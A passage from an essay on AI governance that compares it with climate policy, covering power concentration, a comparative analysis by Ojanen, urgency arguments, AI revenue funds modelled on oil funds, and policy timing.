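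Concentration also helps companies organise against regulation, as Olson's theory predicts. And a government that controlled the supply of chips could use this power to protect its citizens' influence, but it could also use it to become less dependent on them. Government control of carbon emissions poses no similar danger.

### Is climate change the harder problem?

Researchers in several fields have begun to compare the two problems, but they disagree about which is harder. In law, Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about AI.

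Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes: scientific certainty, location, timing, whether effects grow in proportion to their causes, how far past choices limit later ones, accountability, the capacity to respond, and cost. Ojanen suggests that climate change may be the more challenging long-term problem because it sets the interests of present and future generations against each other more clearly. Both problems could also lead to irreversible changes, such as crossing a climate tipping point or losing control of an advanced AI system, so Ojanen recommends precautions in both cases.

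The article in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids". It applies Weitzman's argument about small chances of catastrophe, and adds that with AI the catastrophe could come within several years instead of decades. This makes AI more urgent, but it also weakens the conflict between generations that Ojanen considers so difficult, because the people who gave up some of AI's benefits would often be the same people who kept their influence.

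Resources also draws lessons from energy policy. Alaska, Norway and other oil producers put part of their oil and gas revenue into permanent funds, and the article proposes that the US government do the same with taxes on AI. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for such a fund. It also recommends wage insurance and training for displaced workers, as researchers have proposed for coal communities. These measures would reduce the suffering from lost jobs but would do less to preserve people's influence. Anyone who lived on payments from an AI fund would have a reason to want AI companies to grow, just as people who receive oil dividends have a reason to want more drilling.

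The same article warns that good ideas for climate policy, including carbon prices, are still unused after years of research. AI policies may be needed much sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner, and the timing affects which problem is harder. If AI spreads as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, people will have longer to respond, but more of the loss will fall on a later generation, as it does with climate change. If AI spreads within a few years, more of the people who give something up through restraint will live to benefit from it. But governments would then have to act far faster than they did on climate change, when they took 23 years to get from the UN climate convention to the Paris Agreement.
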